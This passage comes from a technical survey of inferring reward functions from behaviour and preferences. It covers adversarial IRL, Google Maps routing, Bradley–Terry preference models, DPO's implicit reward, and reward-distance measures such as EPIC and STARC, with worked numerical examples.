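Their approach starts by using the logarithm of each action's observed probability as its reward. For the three routes, this gives log 0.6 = −0.51 for A and log 0.3 = −1.20 for B. The difference of 0.69 is the same as under the fitted weights, and dividing it by 0.167 shows that always taking A is worth about $4.15 more per trip than always taking B. In longer tasks, the logarithm differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which leaves such comparisons unchanged. An observer can therefore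 estimate how much better one policy is than another without choosing among the rewards that fit. To estimate the reward itself, the observer has to add a condition, such as setting the reward of a reference action to zero.

The intervals account for errors from limited data. They are valid only if people choose by the softmax rule, and van der Laan and colleagues also treat the discount factor as known.

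### Adversarial methods

Solving the forward problem repeatedly is slow when the environment has no simple model, as with a walking robot. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to imitate the expert should infer a reward. They proved that if an observer fits an unrestricted reward by maximum causal entropy and then trains an agent on it, the agent visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert. An imitator can therefore aim to match those frequencies directly.

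GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. The *discriminator* learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner's policy receives more reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's. Training alternates between the two. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* similarly describes Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the policies found so far.

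If the learner takes route A half the time and the driver takes it 60% of the time, the best discriminator gives a trip on A a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, of being the driver's. This encourages the learner to take A more often. When the learner's shares match the driver's, the probability is 50% for every route. The discriminator then no longer favours any route, which is why GAIL returns a policy and not a reward.

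Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with almost every amount of data they tried. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. Matching a fixed list of features, as Abbeel and Ng did, produced a four-legged robot that performed worse than one moving at random, because those features could not describe what the expert was doing. GAIL's main drawback is that it needed about as many interactions with the environment as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

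Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would remain at the end. In their method, AIRL, the estimated probability that an action came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) )

where π is the learner's policy, which is known, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. When the learner matches the driver, D is still 50%, but for route A this now requires exp(f) = 0.6, so f is log 0.6. This is the same logarithm that van der Laan and colleagues use as a reward. It is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but Fu and colleagues found that when the environment changed, agents trained on it often just mimicked the expert's old actions.

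They therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part containing h has the form of potential shaping, so it can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. Under narrow conditions that Cao and colleagues later clarified, g then provably equals the true reward up to a constant. If the demonstrator cares about the actions themselves, for example how much effort a movement takes, a g that depends only on the state can't represent that preference.

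### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) combined several of these rules in a route-planning system and tested them on real data. The researchers called the work the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. They trained the system on 110 million routes from a two-week period. The reward model had 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual road segments, and training took 1.4 GPU-years.

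The RHIP algorithm assumes that drivers consider many possible paths over the next H road segments, where H is adjustable, and follow the best route after that. The method reduces to maximum margin planning when H is 0, to the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL when H is 1, and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited. Setting H to 10 produced the best routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy.

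Before training the global model, Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine cities and metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of car journeys for which the planned route exactly matched the driver's. A hand-designed baseline scored 42.7%.

| Method | Simple weighted sum | Neural network plus a weight for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
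| Bayesian (most probable reward) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward added between four and five percentage points with every method tested. Maximum margin planning did clearly worse than the other methods, which were within half a point of one another. On this task, the form of the reward mattered more than the rule for choosing among rewards.

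Exact matches rose by about 24% over the hand-designed baseline for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and by about 16% for cars worldwide. The researchers measured the two-wheeler gain only in the nine test areas because they lacked global data. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers may have been following routes that Google had suggested. In those cases, a match is weaker evidence of what the driver would have preferred.

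*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham of what the extra parameters do. Google's map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which corrected the route. Nobody values driving past the gate, so the bonus reflects an error in the map rather than a preference. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

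### Rewards written as code

Few people could find such an error by reading 360 million numbers. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead expresses the reward as a short Python program that a person can read. A language model is shown some of the expert's behaviour and asked to write several reward functions. Each program is scored, using the discriminator from AIRL, on how well it separates the expert's states from those of a random agent. The language model then revises the better programs after seeing the states they got wrong, and the search keeps the highest scorers. In some tasks, the researchers also train an agent on the best program and add its behaviour to the negative examples, so that the next version has to close any loophole the agent found.

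The tests of GRACE used 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert demonstrations per task, GRACE's reward programs ranked every expert state above every negative state. Agents trained on the programs succeeded 92% of the time in a test that combined the tasks, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which used 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a new task, opening the door that matches a key's colour, GRACE reached only 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward.

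GRACE had more difficulty when the state was a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, agents trained on its rewards scored about 5,800 to 5,900, depending on the language model, while GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations scored about 6,500. Finding a reward for each simulated robot took an average of 2,000 calls to a language model.

GRACE's choice of reward depends partly on which programs are plausible according to its language model. This helps explain how GRACE can learn from eight demonstrations, but it can also lead to a reward that is plausible and wrong. In a task that required opening two doors in a particular order, the programs often ignored the order. In a task that required sorting objects into rooms, some programs checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both objects, but not where it had dropped them. Sapora and colleagues note that a relevant negative example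 easily corrects such mistakes.

Readable code makes these mistakes easier to find. The reward for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing correct digits, and 100 when the time is right. According to a comment in the code, the timer doesn't have to be running, so anyone who wanted it to start could see the problem before training an agent.

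The reward for a simulated one-legged hopper is harder to interpret. Its comments describe a bonus for negative values of features 0 and 1, which are typical of the expert, but the code penalizes both negative and positive values. The code also rewards positive values of feature 5, which in the simulator's standard numbering is forward speed, the point of the task. A reader who didn't know the numbering would learn only how the expert's numbers differ from the learner's.

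## Inferring preferences from comparisons and other feedback

A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task, but many people who couldn't write a good summary can still say which of two is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Language-model developers therefore infer rewards largely from comparisons.

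### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual behavioural model for comparisons comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It is Boltzmann rationality with two options and σ = 1. For a prompt x and two answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / ( exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B) ) = logistic( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A's reward is higher by 1, people prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

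To fit a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood:

L(r) = Σ log logistic( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

Suppose 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B. A reward gap of 1 gives a log-likelihood of 73 × log 0.73 + 27 × log 0.27, or about −58. A gap of 0 gives −69, and a gap of 3 gives −86, because it makes the 27 choices of B very improbable. The best fit is log(73/27), or about 0.99.

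With three answers, the model makes a prediction that can be tested. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap in reward is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only half the time, no reward function fits all three results. Auditors also fit this formula to choices made by language models.

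### What comparisons leave open

The formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding any number f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes nothing. Scores of 5 and 4 for two poems fit the same comparison as −3 and −4. So if two bug fixes score 2 and 1, a developer can't conclude that the model is better at poems than at code. This ambiguity does no harm in training, because the model doesn't choose its prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that all these rewards lead to the same best policy in RLHF. Developers often remove the ambiguity by setting the average score for each prompt to zero.

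The gap between two answers' inferred rewards measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which may differ from how much the choice matters. If 99% of raters reject an answer because it has a typo, the other answer's reward is higher by log(99/1), or about 4.6. If only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, that answer's reward is higher by about 0.4.

More data can reduce random error, but only if the observer restricts the rewards in advance. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give an exact condition for a simple case in which every answer is either good or bad. The learner sees sets of answers with the good ones marked, then has to pick a good answer from a new set. If the allowed rewards include every way of making one answer good and the other bad in each of a list of pairs, the labels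 on some pairs give no information about the rest. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when there is a limit to how long such a list can be.

### Feedback as a choice

People also reveal what they want when they push a robot's arm aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to interpret many kinds of feedback with one formula. The observer first specifies the *option set* C, which contains everything the person could have done. A *grounding function* ψ then translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score. The person chooses option c with probability

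P(c) = exp( r(ψ(c)) / σ ) / Σ exp( r(ψ(c′)) / σ )

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

| Feedback | Option set | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
| Push on a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
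| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stay still from now on, or carry on |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or criticism | Praise or criticise | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Suppose a robot is crossing a room, and carrying on is equally likely to be worth 2 more or 2 less than stopping. With σ = 1, a person watching would press the off switch with probability 12% if carrying on is better and 88% if it is worse. The robot should therefore become 88% confident that stopping is better if they press the switch, and 88% confident that carrying on is better if they don't.

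Instructions are also easier to interpret when we consider what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Similar reasoning applies to the state of a room. If a carpet beside a well-used path is untouched, people have probably been avoiding it.

An observer can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent given the reward. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, while comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. They also point out that the kind of feedback someone chooses is evidence about the reward. If a person switches a robot off when they could have nudged it, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough.

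### The wrong option set

An observer sees what a person chose but usually has to guess what else they considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

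Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that the flashy packet is worth 1 more or 1 less to the shopper than the plain one. If it assumes that the shopper compared them, the purchase raises the probability that the flashy packet is worth more to 73%. But if the shopper saw only the flashy packet, they would have bought it either way, so the probability should stay at 50%. Similarly, a robot learns nothing from an unused off switch if the person has left the room.

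Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated the best route across a grid containing lava from their set of options, and a robot inferred the reward using a different set. The researchers compared this robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the person's actual set. In the three cases below, the person and the robot shared at least some options.

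| Who had the best route in their set | How the two sets differed | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Each had routes the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | The robot's set contained all of the person's routes and more | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Each had routes the other lacked | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so a few very bad trials produced the high average in the last row. The robot's inference is worst when the person has only bad options. Suppose the person can demonstrate only two long routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If all the other routes in the robot's set are shorter and cross less lava, the robot will infer that the person likes long routes and lava.

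Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, because a set that includes all the person's real options also includes the worse ones they rejected. But a large set can still mislead the robot. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava without ending there. The robot treated that route as one the person had rejected, and lost 0.666. Most of the simulations used randomly drawn option sets, so they show how serious these errors can be but not how often people's real limitations cause them.

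### Total reward or regret

When people compare two clips of a robot or a game, researchers usually assume that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic( total reward of A − total reward of B )

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip are. Their model uses regret:

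P(A preferred to B) = logistic( regret of B − regret of A )

regret of a clip = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest available after taking action a in s. A clip's regret is therefore the expected return lost through its actions.

Suppose a car gets a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches its destination. In clip A it makes two moves towards the destination, and in clip B it makes two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. Each move away adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the move and 1 for undoing it. Clip B therefore has a regret of 4 and clip A has none, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour A.

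The models can also produce opposite results. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the crash happens after the clip ends. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket likewise earns a high total reward from a bad decision.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips from a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The researchers taught the players these values, so they knew the true reward function. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

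| Model | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. The losses correspond to a typical probability of about 54% for the total reward model and 57% for the regret model. The regret model predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well.

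The difference mattered more when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues inferred rewards from subsets of the human comparisons and trained policies on those rewards. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the total-reward model did, though both always produced them with about 180 or more. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without that batch, the total-reward model produced policies worse than acting at random.

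Regret-based choices can also reveal more about the reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of the same length. Choices based on total reward would therefore be the same whether each move carried a penalty of 1 or a bonus of 1, although an agent with the bonus would avoid ever reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the set of best policies. However, people must be able to recognise good decisions, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

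*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learner then infers the negative of each action's regret, known as its *optimal advantage*, and treats it as a reward. For the car, a move towards the destination gets 0 and a move away gets −2. In a deterministic game, these numbers are the true reward plus potential shaping, with V* as the potential, so they lead to the same best route. But if a road closes, they will still give higher reward to moves along the old route.

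Another approach is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people followed either model closely when the researchers showed them the relevant totals or regrets, or trained them to use that model. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects. When people had to apply their training to a different game, they stopped following one of the two models, perhaps because the task was too tiring. The players' rewards stayed the same, so the differences in their answers came from how the researchers asked.

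For most language-model training, it makes little difference whether preferences are modelled using reward or regret. If people compare complete answers to the same prompt, and each answer counts as a single action that ends the task, an answer's regret is the best possible reward for that prompt minus the answer's own reward. The best possible reward is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. The models differ when people compare parts of a longer task, such as a few turns of a conversation.

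### The reward implicit in a language model

RLHF normally fits a separate reward model before training the language model on it. Rafailov and colleagues combined the two steps in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards good answers but penalises the model π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training.

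1. RLHF seeks the model that maximises E[ r(x, y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.
2. The best model raises the probability of high-reward answers: π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β·log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β·log Z(x).
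4. Because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when Bradley–Terry compares two answers.

The preference probability therefore depends only on the two language models:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic( β·log( π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β·log( π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) )

DPO adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under this formula. The term β·log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward and is called the *implicit reward*. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering in dialogue.

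A model can be unlikely to give an answer that has a high implicit reward. Suppose training raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 4% and lowers that of B from 10% to 8%. With β = 0.5, A's implicit reward is 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69 and B's is 0.5 × log 0.8 = −0.11. The formula predicts that people prefer A 69% of the time, but the model is still twice as likely to write B.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

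Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses only example answers, with no comparisons. The first section described it as behaviour cloning, but *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is also a special case of IRL.

Suppose the writer of the examples maximises causal entropy with σ = 1 and no discounting. If V(s) is the value of the text so far and s′ is the text after adding token a, the log-probability of the token is

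log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When these terms are added up over a complete answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value at the end is zero, so only the value of the prompt, V(s₀), remains:

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀)

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the left-hand side on the example answers. Inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL method from 2021, maximises the right-hand side under the same assumptions.

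The proof assumes that each token leads to exactly one next state, which is true of text. It also assumes no discounting, which, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens as good as a correct answer of 300. It further assumes that the writer chooses tokens by the Boltzmann rule, and that the IRL method has no extra penalty favouring some reward functions over others.

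The last assumption limits what the result implies about objectives. The equation for a single token has the form of potential shaping, so many rewards, including log π(a | s) itself, fit the fine-tuned model equally well. Fine-tuning doesn't determine which of these rewards the writers had.

Li and colleagues nevertheless extracted a useful training signal. They scored each token by its log-probability under the fully fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. When they changed the correct multiplier in one arithmetic answer from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low score. They then used these scores to train four models further by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the original fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. Without subtracting the halfway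 copy's log-probabilities, the win rate was only 40% to 51%. Unsubtracted log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favours short answers.

### Why the implicit reward can differ from the intended one

An implicit reward measures what changed between two language models, and anyone can calculate it for any pair, even if the second was trained on random text. If the example answers were all long and cheerful, the reward would reflect length and cheerfulness along with whatever the designers wanted. The reward also depends on which model serves as the reference. Li and colleagues used the halfway copy because it gave the best results, but an earlier or later copy would have given different rewards for the same final model.

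Implicit rewards can also depend too heavily on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Explicit reward models calculate a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to favour particular words of agreement.

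This happens because training changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens that aren't in the training data. For example, training a model to prefer "yes" to "no" would leave "sure" and "nope" with equal implicit rewards. With longer answers, raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

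In tests on ordinary chat data, implicit rewards also did worse than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. But implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. Earlier, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit reward fitted its training data about as well as an explicit reward model but generalised less well to different data.

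A model's own answers may not reveal its implicit reward either. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. The implicit reward ranked a valid trip above an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, but the models never wrote a valid trip themselves.

An explicit reward model would avoid some of these problems, but it would still learn from raters, who may want something different from the designers and who also make systematic errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite work in which raters interpreted the same written principles differently.

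## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

To test a method for inferring rewards, researchers often choose a reward function, generate behaviour or comparisons from it, and check how close the inferred reward is to the original. Adding up the differences between the two rewards on every transition can make a harmless difference look worse than a serious one.

The cat from the earlier example can stay in a room or change rooms, with γ = 0.9. Under the *kitchen* reward, every step that ends in the kitchen earns 1. The *shaped* reward adds potential shaping to the kitchen reward, with a potential of 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, so it leads to the same behaviour. Under the *arrivals* reward, only the step from the hall into the kitchen earns 1.

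| Move | Kitchen | Shaped | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The absolute differences from the kitchen reward add up to 10 for the shaped reward and only 1 for the arrivals reward. But a cat that optimises the arrivals reward leaves the kitchen as soon as it gets there, so that it can come in again. Starting in the hall, it collects 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, of the kitchen reward. A cat that stays in the kitchen collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, about 4.7 more.

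Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that scale causes similar trouble. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 puts it far from the original without changing any preference. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for being in the kitchen differ by only 0.02, yet a cat with the first will never leave the kitchen and a cat with the second will never enter it.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which removes shaping and scale before comparing two rewards. It starts by converting each reward to a standard form:

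C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. A high potential in a state lowers the reward for every move out of it, so it lowers the average reward for leaving that state by the same amount. Subtracting this average for s and adding the discounted average for s′ therefore cancels the shaping. The last term removes any constant that remains.

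The arrivals reward averages 0.5 for moves out of the hall, 0 for moves out of the kitchen and 0.25 overall. The reward for the step from hall to kitchen therefore becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275.

| Move | Kitchen, standard form | Shaped, standard form | Arrivals, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Kitchen to hall | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
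| Stay in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two columns, over a chosen sample of transitions called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. With all four moves weighted equally, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the kitchen reward. The arrivals reward has a correlation of 0.10 with the kitchen reward, which puts it at distance 0.67, almost as far away as an uncorrelated reward.

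A small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising reward B when the true reward is A. Gleave and colleagues prove that this regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance and ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K depends on how well the sample covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. The bound applies even to environments nobody has tried, provided the sample covers the moves made there, and it falls to zero as D does. At moderate distances it is too loose to be useful. In the cat's case K is 4 and the bound exceeds 300, although no policy can earn more than 10.

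Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance can give a matching lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is zero, however different the rewards.

They tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by several methods, trained new agents on each one, and scored the agents by the true reward. They also repeated the training with the wall moved. The distances below use a sample of random actions.

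| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward itself | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Labels giving the reward of each step | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes. They are little help in ranking the good rewards, among which the differences in return are small.

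### DARD

EPIC averages over transitions between any two states, including ones that are impossible in the current environment. This makes sense if the reward is an explicit formula and a future environment might allow those transitions. But a learned reward model's training data includes no examples of a home robot teleporting across a room, so the model's score for that event is arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment. Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) uses the standard form

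C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC. The cat can make every move between the two rooms, so DARD gives the same distances as EPIC there. In larger environments, the last term can still include impossible jumps from S′ to S″, but these states are at least close together.

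EPIC and DARD ranked two learned rewards differently for a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. With a sample of random actions, EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182). That order was wrong, since policies trained on them earned 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, but the gap was too small to predict how much worse the reward learned from comparisons was.

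In another test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on a learned reward did well, but EPIC measured that reward as 0.69 away from the true one, while DARD measured it as 0.03 away. Wulfe and colleagues had deliberately given the reward model inputs that become unreliable on impossible transitions, so the test is better evidence of how EPIC can fail than of how often it does. They also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that acts in very short time steps, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the real differences.

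### STARC

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not their average. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances, *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC), that does. One version works as follows:

1. Pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and find its expected return V(s) from each state.
2. Replace the reward for each action with E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) ], averaging over the states that can really follow.
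3. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
4. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

With a random policy, step 2 gives the same standard forms as the cat's table. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the kitchen reward, and the arrivals reward is at distance 1.34. The second figure is twice the EPIC distance because this scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

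For a given environment, two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove bounds in both directions. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another because reward B ranks the new policy at least as high. The loss under reward A is then at most

U × (best return under A − worst return under A) × distance

for some constant U. There is also always a switch that loses at least L times the same product, for some positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. The proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions.

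These bounds measure the loss relative to the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound for using ‖R_A‖₂ instead, because individual rewards can be large even when every policy earns nearly the same total. The loss from a policy that does almost as badly as possible may then look small next to ‖R_A‖₂.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Needs the environment's transitions? | Proven link to regret |
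|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, shaping | No | Upper bound |
| DARD | Scale, shaping | Yes, as a model | None |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, redistribution | Yes, though samples are enough | Upper and lower bounds |

Whether a distance should ignore redistribution depends on where the reward will be used. STARC gives a distance of zero between the reward functions of the traveller with the bonus for a clear road and the penalty for a jam and the traveller who only counts minutes, although they choose different roads once jams become more common. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can calculate STARC with the new environment's transitions, but this requires knowing that environment in advance. EPIC is safer when the new environment is unknown.

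To compare the distances with actual regret, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, along with 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. Small changes in how size and distance were measured could greatly affect the correlation. Using sums of absolute values for both raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination of measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052.

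Estimates from samples are less reliable. On the robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The distance was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but the values meant little by themselves. The theory has still proved useful without estimates. Skalse and Abate use STARC to analyse how far an inferred reward can be from the truth when the behavioural model is wrong.

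### When data cover few transitions

A recorded dataset usually contains only a small fraction of the conceivable transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that these gaps make EPIC less accurate because its estimate divides by the number of transitions expected with full coverage, not the number in the data. If the cat's record lacked the move from kitchen to hall, the estimated average for leaving the kitchen under the shaped reward would be 0.5/2 = 0.25 instead of −2.25, and the shaping would no longer cancel.

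In an eight-state example, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped the same reward in 1,000 random ways. EPIC's standard form should give the same number for every version, and it did when the data were complete. The results had a standard deviation of 2.8 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing, although the original reward was only 1.

The *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) averages over transitions as they occur in the data. This alone would not remove all the shaping, so SRRD adds four more averages whose potentials cancel what remains. On 20 × 20 grids, SRRD needed much less data than EPIC or DARD to identify shaped copies of a reward.

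Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward, by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. SRRD's advantage was clearest for rewards to which the researchers had themselves added shaping. On hospital records, accuracy was only about 54% to 63% with every distance.

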